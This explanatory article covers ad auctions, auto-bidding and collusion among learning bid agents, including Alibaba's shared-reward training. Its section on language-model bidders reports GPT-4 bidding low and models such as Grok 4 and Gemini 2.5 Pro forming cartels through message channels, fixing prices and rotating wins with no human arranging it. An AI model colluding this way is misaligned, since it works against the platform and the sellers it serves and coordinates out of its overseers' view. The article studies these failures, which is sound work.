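# Platform revenue constraints and shared objectives as defences against collusion among automated ad bidders

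## Background: ad auctions and the software that bids in them

Auto-bidding is the use of software to set an advertiser's bids in online ad auctions. The advertiser states a goal, such as the most sales possible, and limits, such as a daily budget, and the software works out a bid for each ad slot. The platform that sells the slots often supplies the software too, so it may bid for many advertisers who compete with each other. If the platform trains the bidding programs to cooperate, they can learn to bid so low that the winner pays it almost nothing. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, have built two safeguards into training: a minimum for the platform's revenue, and an objective shared by all the programs that also counts the sales of advertisers who still bid by hand.

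### How a platform sells one ad slot

When a shopper types "running shoes" into a shopping site, the platform gathers the ads that could fill the slot. It predicts each ad's click rate, the probability that this shopper clicks on it, and its purchase rate, the probability that a click ends in a sale. Each ad also carries a bid, the most that its advertiser will pay for a click. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual ranking rule, in which the platform multiplies each ad's bid by its click rate and shows the ad with the highest product. The advertiser pays only if the shopper clicks, so a high bid on an ad that nobody clicks would earn the platform nothing. The purchase rate doesn't affect this ranking, but the advertiser or its software uses it earlier to decide what a click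 is worth.

The runner-up determines the price. If the winner has click rate c₁ and the runner-up has click rate c₂ and bid b₂, the winner pays, per click,

price = (c₂ × b₂) / c₁

which is the lowest bid that would still have tied for first place. Suppose one ad has a click rate of 5% and a bid of 2, and another has a click rate of 2% and a bid of 4. The products are 0.10 and 0.08. The first ad wins despite its lower bid, and its advertiser pays 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.60 for a click. Since only one showing in twenty leads to a click, the platform earns 0.08 per showing on average. That is exactly the runner-up's product, and the winner's own bid has no effect on it.

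When click rates are equal, they cancel out and the auction becomes a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. Suppose advertiser A values a slot at 10 and advertiser B values it at 6. If both bid what the slot is worth to them, A wins, pays 6 and is 4 better off. A cannot do better, because a bid of 7 would leave the price at 6 and a bid of 5 would lose the slot. B could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for a slot it values at 6. In a single auction of this kind, truthful bidding is the best choice for each bidder whatever the other does.

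Pages with several slots use an extension of the rule, the generalized second-price auction (GSP), in which each advertiser pays just enough to stay ahead of the ad below. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2005) traces GSP to Google's search ads in 2002. Before that, the search-ad company Overture charged advertisers their own bids, and the bids never settled. In the paper's example, two slots draw 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three bidders value a click at $10, $4 and $2. Under Overture's rule, the $4 bidder offers $2.01 to be sure of a slot, the $10 bidder offers $2.02 to stay on top, the $4 bidder goes to $2.03, and so on. Under GSP, the three can bid their values, and the two winners pay $4 and $2 a click.

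That stability, however, depends on the difference in clicks between the slots. If the lower slot drew 199 clicks, the top bidder would gain (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200 in first place but (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592 in second, so it would do better to bid below $4. With several slots, then, truthful bidding is generally not a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single bidder can gain by changing its own. Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming one winner per auction, which makes GSP the same as the second-price auction.

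Commercial auctions add further rules. Google requires ads to meet minimum quality thresholds and gives two ads with similar ranks a similar chance of winning. Google says an advertiser with no eligible rival below it pays a reserve price, which is a minimum set by the auction's rules. A reserve price keeps payments above zero, however low rival bids are.

### Budgets and auto-bidding

Truthful bidding is no longer the best policy when one budget has to cover many auctions. Suppose an advertiser has 12 to spend, the slots on offer through the day alternate between being worth 10 and 7 to it, and the highest rival bid is always 6. If it bids truthfully, it wins the first two slots at 6 each and exhausts its budget for a total value of 17. If it multiplies every bid by 0.7, it bids 7 and 4.9 instead. It then loses the slots worth 7 but wins two worth 10, for a total value of 20 at the same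 cost. Scaling all bids so that the budget lasts is called pacing.

Auto-bidding software does this arithmetic on a large scale. In the version that Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, study, the software for advertiser i chooses bids to

maximise Σₜ vᵢₜ xᵢₜ  subject to  Σₜ pₜ xᵢₜ ≤ Bᵢ

where vᵢₜ is the value of slot t to the advertiser, xᵢₜ is 1 if the advertiser wins it and 0 if not, pₜ is the price and Bᵢ is the budget. Another common limit concerns return on ad spend, the value an advertiser wins divided by what it pays, which must not drop below a stated target. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers, set out both. They also separate advertisers who care only about the value they win from advertisers who care about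 value minus payment. For the latter, with a budget, the best bid in a truthful auction is v / (1 + α). The number α is zero if money is plentiful and grows as the budget tightens. The software cannot know the right α in advance, so it raises α after auctions that cost more than the budget's average share and lowers it after cheaper ones.

Google, the largest ad platform, says more than 80% of its advertisers use automated bidding. Its *Smart Bidding* product sets a bid in each auction using signals such as device, location and time of day. Advertisers who still set bids by hand are called self-bidding advertisers. The platform's programs compete against their bids but do not control them.

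### One company in several roles

Outside firms can also run auto-bidding software, and researchers long pictured it that way, with the bidding service, the seller of ad space and the exchange between them as separate parties. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PlatformBid* that companies such as Meta, TikTok and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou now do all three jobs themselves. Such a platform owns the ad slots, runs the auction, trains the bidding agents and collects the payments.

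The roles can conflict. Rijo (2026), in *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, reports that on August 17, 2026 Google changed how it bids for campaigns short of budget. Until then, a campaign with a target of $10 per sale could keep making sales at $5 each if the software found them. Google's bidding now pushes the cost per sale towards $10. If it rose all the way to the target, a daily budget of $100 that used to buy 20 sales would buy 10. Rijo is openly critical of Google, but the example comes from Google's own announcement, and it illustrates how much the platform decides when it translates an advertiser's goal into bids. In this case the software bids higher than some advertisers would like. Collusion among agents would instead keep bids too low, at the platform's expense.

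Three totals describe how such a market is doing:

- *Platform revenue* is the total that advertisers pay the platform. When A beats B and pays 6, revenue is 6.
- *Social welfare*, in this literature, is the total value that all advertisers win, before subtracting payments. In the same auction it is 10, the value of the slot to A.
- *Gross merchandise volume* (GMV) is the money value of the sales that the ads bring about. Guan and colleagues estimate it for each showing as click rate × purchase rate × item price. An ad for shoes at 50, with a click rate of 5% and a purchase rate of 4%, has an expected GMV of 0.10.

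Welfare and GMV often move together, but they can differ because some advertisers set the software to pursue clicks or additions to the shopping cart instead of sales. Neither total includes what advertisers pay for ads. Those payments move money from advertiser to platform, so their size doesn't change either total as long as the same ads win.

### How the bidding agents learn

Formulas such as v / (1 + α) rely on many assumptions about the market, and platforms have increasingly turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts it with older planning methods that need a full model of how the world responds. Reinforcement learning needs only samples, each recording the situation, the program's action, what it gained and the next situation.

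The program is the agent, and what it can see is its observation. In the system of Wen and colleagues, the agent observes its remaining budget, the value of the current slot and the number of slots still to come. Its action is a bid. Its reward is the value of the slot if it wins and nothing if it loses. The agent keeps an estimate, written Q(o, b), of the total reward that should follow from bidding b after observation o, and after each auction training moves that estimate towards

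r + γ max Q(o′, b′)

that is, the reward just received plus the best total it now expects from the next observation o′, discounted by a factor γ of at most 1. The price is missing from the reward. Paying less helps the agent only because it leaves more budget for later slots.

Other designs give the agent a coarser task. In Yang and colleagues' design, the agent adjusts the multipliers in a bidding formula, and the formula sets each bid. Real platforms typically update these multipliers at intervals such as 30 minutes.

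In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same environment. The designer can train them as competitors, with individual rewards, or as a team, with a shared reward. With individual rewards, each agent receives only the value it wins. If advertiser A wins a slot worth 10 to it, A's agent gets 10 and advertiser B's gets 0. With a shared reward, every agent receives the sum of these values, called social welfare, so both agents get 10.

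Much of the earlier work avoided the multi-agent problem by training each agent as though its rivals' bids were fixed. In their survey, Aggarwal and colleagues derive bidding formulas this way, but note that the price an advertiser faces depends on the other bids, which may also come from software. The assumption is reasonable for one small advertiser in a large market, but it fails when a platform trains most of the market's agents together, because the price one agent treats as fixed is another agent's current bid, which changes as that agent learns.

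Suppose A's agent trains on old records in which B always bid 6. It learns that slots cost 6 and plans its budget around that price. But B's agent now bids 1, so slots are far cheaper than A's agent expects, its budget lasts much longer, and it meets situations that the records never contained. If it adapts by lowering its own bid to 3, B's agent can take the slot by bidding 4. Welfare then drops from 10 to 6, even though each agent responded sensibly to what the other had been doing.

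*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) notes that Q-learning, the method of updating Q described above, is guaranteed to converge only for a single learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Other learners remove that guarantee because each of them changes the environment for the rest. Interaction between learners also makes testing harder. Yang and colleagues criticise AuctionNet, a large public dataset for bidding research, because its standard test replaces one advertiser at a time and replays everyone else's recorded bids. This test cannot show what happens when a platform gives the same new program to all its advertisers, so Yang and colleagues run 48 advertisers' agents against each other in their own benchmark.

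A platform also cannot avoid the problem by trying every combination of bids. With 10 possible bids, 2 ads and 3 auctions, there are already a million (10⁶) combinations. Guan and colleagues, who worked on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, describe such platforms as having millions of advertisers and hundreds of billions of auctions a day.

### When the runner-up bids almost nothing

In the earlier example, A values the slot at 10 and B values it at 6, with equal click rates and no reserve price. Suppose A keeps bidding 10 while B's bid falls from 6 to 0.01, for whatever reason.

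| | B bids 6 | B bids 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | A | A |
| Social welfare | 10 | 10 |
| Platform revenue | 6 | 0.01 |
| A's value minus payment | 4 | 9.99 |
| Value that B wins | 0 | 0 |

The same ad appears to the same shopper, so GMV does not change either. B gives up nothing, because it would have lost this auction anyway. Almost all of the platform's 6 has passed to A. Guan and colleagues observe that across whole markets, too, extremely low bids do not reduce the advertisers' total profit, and they make cost limits easy to meet. A platform that judged its agents only by welfare or GMV would therefore see nothing wrong.

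An advertiser that sets its own bids can keep the price up. If a third advertiser, C, values the slot at 5 and bids that amount by hand, A pays 5 however low B bids. Guan and colleagues accept that such advertisers soften the problem, but the protection shrinks as more of them switch to auto-bidding. Once C lets the platform's software bid for it, the price depends entirely on what the agents have learned.

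## What counts as collusion when the bidders are learning programs

Bid suppression is the neutral term for bids and revenue below the competitive level. Collusion is bid suppression that occurs because the bidders act, or have learned to act, in their joint interest against the seller. Low revenue alone does not prove collusion. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, points out that the same shortfall can come from a program that has tried too few bids, one that is saving a limited budget, or one that has learned to punish its rivals.

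### Four causes of the same low price

Suppose two advertisers each value a slot at 10, and a platform sells 100 such slots a day in second-price auctions. Competition should push the price close to 10, but the platform collects only 2 per slot, or 200 a day.

The advertisers may have formed a bidding ring, an agreement to keep bids down. One common form is rotation, in which the members take turns to win and the member whose turn it is to lose bids low. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, work out when rotation holds together without a contract. Take a slot worth 1 to both members, and suppose that any cheating sends them back to full competition, which leaves almost no profit for either. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the member whose turn it is wins with a bid just above zero. The other member could outbid it and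 gain almost 1 at once. If it waits instead, it wins the next auction and every second one after that, which is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

where γ is the weight it puts on profit one auction later. Waiting beats cheating when γ is above about 0.62. In a second-price auction the ring needs no patience at all. The member whose turn it is can bid its full value and still pay only the other's tiny bid, so a cheater would have to pay that full value and would gain nothing.

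Two agents can come to bid low without any agreement, even when each learns from its own advertiser's profit and has no contact with the other.

A common reward can have the same effect. If the reward is social welfare, it does not depend on what the winner pays, so training does not push the losing bid up. If the reward also subtracts payments, it is 0 at a price of 10 and 8 at a price of 2, so training pushes the price down. The agents are then doing what the platform trained them to do, even though this lowers the platform's revenue.

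Or the advertisers may be short of money. If each has a budget of 100 a day, pacing limits their total spending to 200, so the average price cannot exceed 2 however hard they compete.

Prices would look much the same in each case. Bidders in the ring and bidders that share a common reward are colluding, but bidders with tight budgets are not. Researchers disagree about whether bidders that learn separately are colluding, and they have studied that case the most.

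### Separate learners in first-price and second-price auctions

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, credit Banchio and Skrzypacz with the first analysis of collusion in auctions for display ads, such as web banners. In their deliberately simple set-up, two Q-learning agents bid against each other a million times for an item that was always worth 1 to both. Each agent could choose from 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95, and kept one reward estimate per bid. It usually made the bid with the highest estimate, but occasionally made a random one. It had no other memory of earlier auctions and did not see its rival's bids. The researchers ran this simulation 1,000 times for each auction format.

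In the second-price auction, both agents ended up bidding 0.95, the highest bid available, and the seller earned 0.95 per auction. In the first-price auction, the seller earned 0.24 on average. Standard theory predicts the same revenue in both formats, because the only Nash equilibrium in a single auction of either format is for both agents to bid 0.95.

The gap comes from what happens after an agent tries a new bid. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.70 when it does, an average of 0.35. One agent tries 0.35, wins every auction, earns 0.65 and stays there. The other now earns nothing, so it tries different bids until it also arrives at 0.35. Each then averages only 0.325. But an agent updates only the estimate for the bid it has just made, so its estimate for 0.30 may still reflect the higher average from before. Sooner or later both return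 to 0.30, and the agents keep cycling among low bids without settling.

In a second-price auction, an agent that raises its bid above its rival's pays the rival's bid, however high its own bid is. It has no reason to stop at 0.35 rather than 0.80, so the next time the two agents bid the same amount, that amount tends to be higher.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this account against others by changing one feature at a time. Letting agents explore only neighbouring bids barely changed the results. When both agents started at 0.40 with plenty of exploration, the second-price bidders returned to fully competitive bids, while the first-price bidders stayed low. When the researchers biased exploration towards low bids, low bids appeared in second-price auctions too.

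The same account suggests a remedy, which is for the seller to reveal the winning bid. An agent can then work out what each of the 19 bids would have earned and update every estimate at once. When both agents bid 0.35, each can see that 0.30 would have lost, so the estimate for 0.30 falls and neither returns to it. In 500 runs with this rule, first-price bids rose almost to the competitive level. Google began telling bidders the minimum winning bid in 2019, when it moved the display auctions in its Ad Manager product from second-price to first-price. But Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents that remember past bids could use the same information to coordinate, for example by taking turns.

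It is less clear how often separate learners would drift like this in a real market. Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low first-price bids, but the effect disappeared under other settings of the Q-learning agents and when those agents faced other common learning programs. They also offer a different explanation for low revenue in first-price auctions. Firms that bid for advertisers often aim for the highest return on investment, (value − price) / price, instead of the highest profit. For a slot worth 10, cutting the price from 5 to 2 raises profit from 5 to 8 but raises the return from 100% to 400%. Such bidders have a stronger reason to bid low when they pay their own bid. With few competitors, they pay less in first-price than in second-price auctions even in equilibrium, without colluding.

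### Competition and budgets matter more than the learning rule

Rawat's experiments covered a wider range of bidders and changed up to ten features at once. In this factorial design, each feature took a high or low value, and the simulations ran through many combinations to separate the effect of each feature from the rest. Some bidders used Q-learning. Others used contextual bandit methods, such as LinUCB and Thompson sampling, which estimate what each bid would earn in the current situation and ignore its effect on later auctions. The remaining bidders knew what each slot was worth and only paced their budgets.

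For each experiment, the table lists the feature with the largest effect on revenue and the size of that effect as a share of the experiment's average revenue.

| Bidders | Most important change | Effect on revenue | First-price revenue compared with second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | From 2 to 4 bidders | +21% | +1% (not significant) |
| Q-learning, varying values | From 2 to 4 bidders | +24% | −11% |
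| LinUCB | From 2 to 4 bidders | +57% | −19% |
| Thompson sampling | From 2 to 4 bidders | +21% | −9% |
| Pacing, multiplicative updates | Budgets four times as large | +94% | +9% |
| Pacing, feedback controller | Budgets four times as large | +72% | +29% |

Internal settings such as the learning rate hardly mattered by comparison.

The first row seems to contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz, who found 0.24 against 0.95. Part of the difference arises because Rawat's figure averages over agents that ignore the future and agents that weigh it heavily, and over agents that update one estimate at a time and agents that update all of them. First-price auctions did relatively worse when agents weighed the future heavily and when they updated one estimate at a time, and Banchio and Skrzypacz used that combination.

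In Rawat's estimates, when Q-learning agents remembered the previous winning bid, revenue was about 4% higher with fixed values but about 22% lower with varying ones. The drop is consistent with the warning about memory, but agents with more to remember also learn more slowly, which could also explain it.

The reversal in the last column is the main danger for a platform trying to diagnose low bids. Most of the learning bidders paid less in first-price auctions, so a platform that suspects collusion might switch to second-price ones. If its bidders are actually pacing their budgets, the switch would cut revenue by about 8% with one of Rawat's pacing programs and 22% with the other. Rawat calls this a false positive because pacing looks like collusion in the data but needs the opposite remedy. Nor can a platform assume that first-price auctions always raise more from realistic bidders, since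 the return-maximising bidders of Bichler and colleagues paid less in them.

Rawat did not try to establish whether the learning agents were coordinating, arguing that a platform needs to know which changes raise revenue, whatever happens inside the programs. Knowing this is enough to choose an auction format, but it does not settle whether low bids among separate learners count as collusion.

### Whether collusion requires punishment

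Economists usually explain cartels by punishment: a seller doesn't undercut the others because it expects a price war in return. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found this pattern among Q-learning agents that set prices in a simulated market. After one agent cut its price, the other cut too, and prices then recovered gradually. In 2023, as Rawat summarises, they called collusion genuine if the agents have learned to reward cooperation and punish deviation, and spurious if the agents have merely explored too little to discover that another price would earn more.

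On this view, spurious collusion is a failure of learning, and better programs should avoid it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, instead define collusion by its result, as any price above the competitive level that learning programs reach without human design. The result is what matters to a seller in an auction, who loses the same money whatever the cause. Neither definition is enough for a court, because, as Rawat notes, US and European law both require evidence of an agreement or a concerted practice, and programs that learn separately leave none.

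The first-price bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz fit neither of Calvano's categories well. They cannot punish a rival, because they keep no record of what it did. They also did not simply stop exploring too soon, since their bids stayed low in a run of 100 million auctions with exploration fixed at a probability of one in a thousand. That rate is very low, though, and the run does not show what a much higher one would do.

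Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested whether punishment is necessary for prices to rise. Their agents were sellers, whose high prices correspond to low bids in an auction. Keeping the same rival throughout training, rather than changing rivals, raised profits by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. Prices rose just as much in the half of the conditions where the part of the agent that set prices had no access to the rival's price and so could not punish a price cut.

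Arslan and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price and watched how the other responded. A second cut looks like retaliation, but it may only be the most profitable response to a cheaper competitor. When the rival could see the first cut, this ordinary response accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment, and the rest was too uncertain to show that the agents had learned to punish. The researchers suspect a process called spontaneous coupling, in which two agents that keep meeting learn from the same run of prices, so a period of good results raises both agents' estimates together. About half of the predictions they derived from this idea came true.

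A regulator who looked only for punishment would therefore miss some cases. The regulator could instead check for profitable deviations, which are bids that would have earned an agent more against what its rivals actually did. In the experiment by Arslan and colleagues, this check flagged most of the high prices that arose with hidden rivals. It would also flag first-price bidders who bid 0.30, since a bid of 0.35 would nearly double an agent's profit.

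In second-price auctions, however, the check can fail completely. In the earlier auction, A bids its full value of 10 and B, which values the slot at 6, bids only 0.01. Neither can profit by changing its bid, yet the platform earns 0.01. Banchio and Skrzypacz make the same point about rotation, noting that a single second-price auction is already in equilibrium when one bidder bids its full value and the other bids zero. Alibaba's researchers model their auctions as second-price, so their bidders could pass both a test for punishment and a test for missed profits while the platform earns almost nothing.

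### Bidders built on language models

Fish and colleagues repeated the first-price auction with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. In March 2024 they had two copies bid for an item of fixed value v over 300 rounds, in 24 separate runs. After each round, the agents learned what bid would have won and wrote notes for themselves to use in the next round. The instructions came in two versions, which differed only in whether one clause reminded the agent that lower bids mean lower payments and higher profits or that higher bids win more often.

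Agents reminded about payments each earned 0.115v per round on average, and agents reminded about winning each earned 0.006v. Since one of the two agents always won, the seller received about 0.77v per round with the payment reminder and 0.99v with the winning reminder. The agents with the payment reminder bid low even though they could see the winning bid, a disclosure that had restored competition among Q-learning bidders. Unlike the Q-learning bidders, they also had a record of the last 100 rounds.

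The experiment was small, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to repeat their main experiment, in which the agents are sellers, but they did not repeat the auction. The sellers' average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

Their pricing experiment with GPT-4 also offers some evidence on punishment. The researchers went back to a point in a finished run, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose its price again. Its prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. So the prospect of retaliation can raise these agents' prices, although the effect of a single sentence was small.

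Later experiments let the models talk to each other. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated market with three buyers, three sellers and an optional message channel. The agents ran on models from around mid-2025, with instructions that told them to maximise profit and did not mention coordination. Models from every developer in the test formed cartels in some games, agreeing on minimum prices or taking turns to win. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and rated how illegal each agent's conduct was on a 10-point scale. Grok 4 scored 7 or higher in 75% of games, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39% and Grok 3 Beta in 19%.

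A model's score is weak evidence that conduct was illegal, and most of the cases involve sellers raising their prices, not buyers lowering their bids. But the messages contain explicit proposals to fix prices and rotate wins, so programs can form a bidding ring that no human arranged. Blocking messages between members of the same side did not end the problem, because some sellers then agreed on prices with individual buyers.

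Without messages, the outcome varies by model. Arslan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models charged more when they faced the same rival throughout, but only if the prompt left out the rival's price. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B charged high prices whether or not the rival changed.

### Testing for each cause

A platform that trains the agents can change one condition, retrain them and compare the bids, which an outside observer cannot do. The table shows the result to expect from each cause.

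| Cause of low bids | If agents explore more | If budgets grow | If each agent gets its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding ring | No change | No change | No change |
| Separate learners | Bids should rise | No change | No change, since rewards are already separate |
| Common reward | Little change | No change | Bids should rise |
| Tight budgets | No change | Bids rise | No change |

The budget test has the best support. In the example of two advertisers who can each spend 100 a day, doubling both budgets raises the highest possible average price from 2 to 4. In Rawat's simulations, quadrupling budgets raised revenue by an amount equal to most of average revenue.

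Making the agents explore more is a less reliable test. Rawat cites a proof by Connor Douglas and colleagues that bandit learners avoid collusive outcomes if they never stop exploring at random. But in Rawat's experiments, more exploration lowered revenue by about 7% with LinUCB and 8% with Thompson sampling. If bids rise when agents explore more, poor learning probably caused the low bids. If bids stay low, the agents may still have drifted there or learned to punish.

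Separating the rewards is most informative in second-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents had separate rewards and competed fully in that format, so a price that recovers after the change suggests that the common reward had kept it low. In a first-price auction, agents might return to low bids even with separate rewards, so the price could stay low even if the common reward originally caused the low bids.

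None of these changes would expose a ring among advertisers, or among clients of the same advertising agency, because the members make their agreement outside the training. To detect such a ring, the platform has to look for messages between the members or a rotation of winners that budgets and values cannot explain.

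## A shared objective: what it prevents and what it causes

Whether agents with a shared reward learn to bid low depends on what that reward measures. Let V be social welfare (the total value that advertisers win) and P be the platform's revenue. Together, the advertisers keep V − P.

### What the agents share

A reward of V − P gives the agents the same aim as a bidding ring. In the auction where A values the slot at 10 and B values it at 6, the reward when A wins is 10 minus B's bid, so it is highest when B bids nothing.

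The platform could try to correct this by counting itself as a member of the team and adding its revenue to the reward, which becomes V − P + P = V. Because the price cancels out, the agents no longer have a reason to bid low, but they have no reason to bid high either.

GMV leaves the price open in the same way. Guan and colleagues derive the bids that maximise total GMV in a single auction, in which each ad bids

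α × purchase rate × item price

with the same multiplier α for every ad. The platform ranks ads by click rate × bid, which is now α times each ad's expected GMV, so the ad with the highest expected GMV wins for any positive α. Suppose two ads have expected GMV of 0.10 and 0.06 per showing. With α at 0.2, the winner pays 0.012 per showing on average. With α at 0.002, it pays 0.00012, and the expected GMV is still 0.10. Maximising GMV settles the order of the bids but not their size.

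Rewarding V + P, which counts revenue twice, has the opposite fault. B's agent should bid just under A's bid, which takes away almost all of A's gain. Since the agents control both bids, they can also bid more than the slot is worth. If A bids 20 and B bids 19, A pays 19 for a slot worth 10, and the reward is 29 instead of 16. Only A's budget would limit the price.

### Why budgets favour low bids

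The price of a single slot doesn't affect a reward of V, but prices do affect it when one budget has to cover a series of slots. Suppose a platform sells two slots, one after the other. Bidder A values both at 10 and has a budget of 6. Bidder B values the first at 6 and the second at 2, and has plenty of money. A bids 10 for as long as it can pay.

If B bids truthfully, A pays 6 for the first slot and has nothing left. B then takes the second slot, which is worth only 2 to it, and pays nothing because it has no rival. If B bids zero both times, A wins both slots for free. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which B bids 4 and then 2.

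| B's bids | Total value V | Revenue P | V − P | V + P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 (truthful) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 and 2 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| 0 and 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Agents that share V as their reward gain 8 by moving away from truthful bids, but they don't need to bid zero to gain it. A can afford both slots as long as B's two bids total at most 6, so the platform could have collected its full 6 without any loss of value.

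But B's agent may not have the information to locate that limit. The agents of Wen and colleagues, for example, do not receive their rivals' budgets as input. If A's budget were 5 instead of 6, bids of 4 and 2 would leave A with 1, too little for the second slot, and V would drop back to 12. Bids of zero give 20 whatever A's budget is. In slots its rival should win, an agent that learns by trial and error will therefore sometimes lose reward by bidding too high, but never by bidding too low.

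Agents can all shrink their bids in proportion. If every agent bids a tenth as much as before, the order of the bids stays the same, prices fall by 90%, and budgets last up to ten times as long. Agents cannot bid zero everywhere, because each has to win the slots worth most to its own advertiser. Advertisers who bid by hand also limit how low the agents can bid, since an agent that bids too little loses the slot to one of them.

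### The first shared rewards at Alibaba

Alibaba's researchers first turned to shared rewards to stop separately trained agents from worsening each other's results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018) gave each ad its own agent. Once an hour, the agent chose a multiplier, and the ad's bid in each search was that multiplier times the predicted purchase rate. The aim was to sell as much as possible for a given amount of ad spending.

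The researchers first tested the program on ten ads that shared no keywords and so did not compete. Sales per unit of ad spending rose by an average of 35.04% compared with the platform's earlier fixed bids per keyword. When they ran the program on 1,000 ads at once, the gain was only 6.29%, which they attributed to competition among the agents. They then gave each agent a second reward, the total sales of all the ads, and the gain rose to 13.01%. Rawat notes that the paper does not give the weights of the two rewards.

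This improvement came from a larger share of clicks leading to a purchase, because the agents had become better at leaving each shopper to the ad most likely to make a sale. That share rose by 12.62% with the shared reward and by only 3.12% without it. Cheaper clicks do not explain the improvement. With the shared reward, the cost per click was 0.74% below that of the old fixed bids, and without it 3.36% below.

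So this early test showed no sign of bid suppression, but it was a weak test because each agent still had its own sales in its reward, and bids from many ads outside the test were probably holding prices up. Zhao and colleagues measured results for advertisers and did not report the platform's total revenue.

Jin, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, went further and replaced individual rewards. In their paper, "revenue" means the merchants' sales, not what the merchants pay for ads. They used records from Taobao's home page covering almost 295,000 merchants. They sorted the merchants into three groups by sales and gave each group one agent, which could raise or lower the merchants' own bids by up to 90%. They set the budgets at a third of what the merchants' hand-set bids would have cost without any limit. All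 the results come from a simulator that replayed three hours of traffic.

The researchers added the agents to the team one at a time, while the remaining groups kept their hand-set bids. In the last row, included for comparison, each agent was rewarded for its own group's sales. Figures are average sales in yuan.

| Bidding | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bids set by hand | 231 | 817 | 4,299 | 5,347 |
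| Group 1's agent shares the total | 4,040 | 806 | 4,157 | 9,004 |
| Agents of groups 1 and 2 share the total | 3,370 | 7,088 | 4,110 | 14,569 |
| All three agents share the total | 1,185 | 698 | 17,617 | 19,501 |
| All three agents, individual rewards | 1,590 | 4,763 | 11,845 | 18,199 |

Sharing the total among all three agents raised it by 7%, from 18,199 with individual rewards to 19,501. But group 2's sales fell from 4,763 to 698, below even the 817 it had with hand-set bids. This loss is better established than the gain in the total. The total's standard deviation between runs was 757 under individual rewards and 1,144 under shared ones, so the gain of 1,302 is not much larger than the variation between runs. Group 2's standard deviations were 721 and 100, while its sales fell by more than 4,000.

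Group 2's agent was rewarded for total sales across all groups, so its reward didn't fall when a sale moved to group 3, and it rose if the sale became larger. The merchants in group 2 would have reason to object. In the shared-reward runs, the merchants together spent over 99% of their budgets, so group 2 probably paid about as much as before for a seventh of the sales. Jin and colleagues argue that higher total sales are good for shoppers and, in the long run, for the platform's income, but that does little for a merchant who can take the same budget to another site.

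The same 99% figure explains why this experiment provides little evidence about collusion. When advertisers spend their full budgets, the platform collects the same total whatever the agents learn. The design may also have made low bids harder to learn. One agent bid for a whole group, so if the winner and the runner-up belonged to the same group, a lower multiplier reduced both bids. Guan and colleagues later criticised this system and that of Zhao and colleagues because neither contained anything to prevent collusion if budgets were larger or if advertisers' own bids were rarer.

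### What happened to revenue

Wen and colleagues tested this with two agents in a small simulated market. The agents drew their slot values from the same distribution and trained for 50,000 episodes to maximise either their own winnings or their combined winnings. The researchers varied the total budget and how the agents divided it. They later ran a similar comparison on records of about 705,000 ad showings on Alibaba's platform, with three agents bidding on behalf of advertisers seeking clicks, sales and additions to the shopping cart.

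The table compares the two kinds of reward. The units differ between the small market and the replay, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Test | Welfare, individual rewards | Welfare, shared reward | Revenue, individual rewards | Revenue, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, ample budgets | 56–58 | 64 | 69–85 | 26–30 |
| Replay, equal budgets | 104.1 | 104.3 | 86.8 | 66.9 |
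| Replay, unequal budgets | 99.6 | 103.0 | 85.0 | 52.9 |

With ample budgets, the shared reward raised welfare in the two-agent market by 10% to 14% and cut revenue by 58% to 69%. Wen and colleagues call this collusion and say the agents learned to bid low to save their budgets, as in the example with two slots. In the replay, the platform lost 23% of its revenue when advertisers had equal budgets, and the gain in welfare was smaller than the variation between runs. When budgets were unequal, the platform lost 38%, but welfare rose by more than 3%.

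Some of the lost revenue may have come from overbidding rather than competition. Because the individual rewards leave out the price, an agent with money to spare gains by bidding more than the slot is worth. For example, B's agent would bid 11 for a slot worth 6 if that beat A's bid of 10, and A's agent would learn to bid 12 in response. The revenue of 69 to 85 therefore probably includes some overbidding, but the two-agent experiment had no truthful bidders for comparison, so it doesn't show how much.

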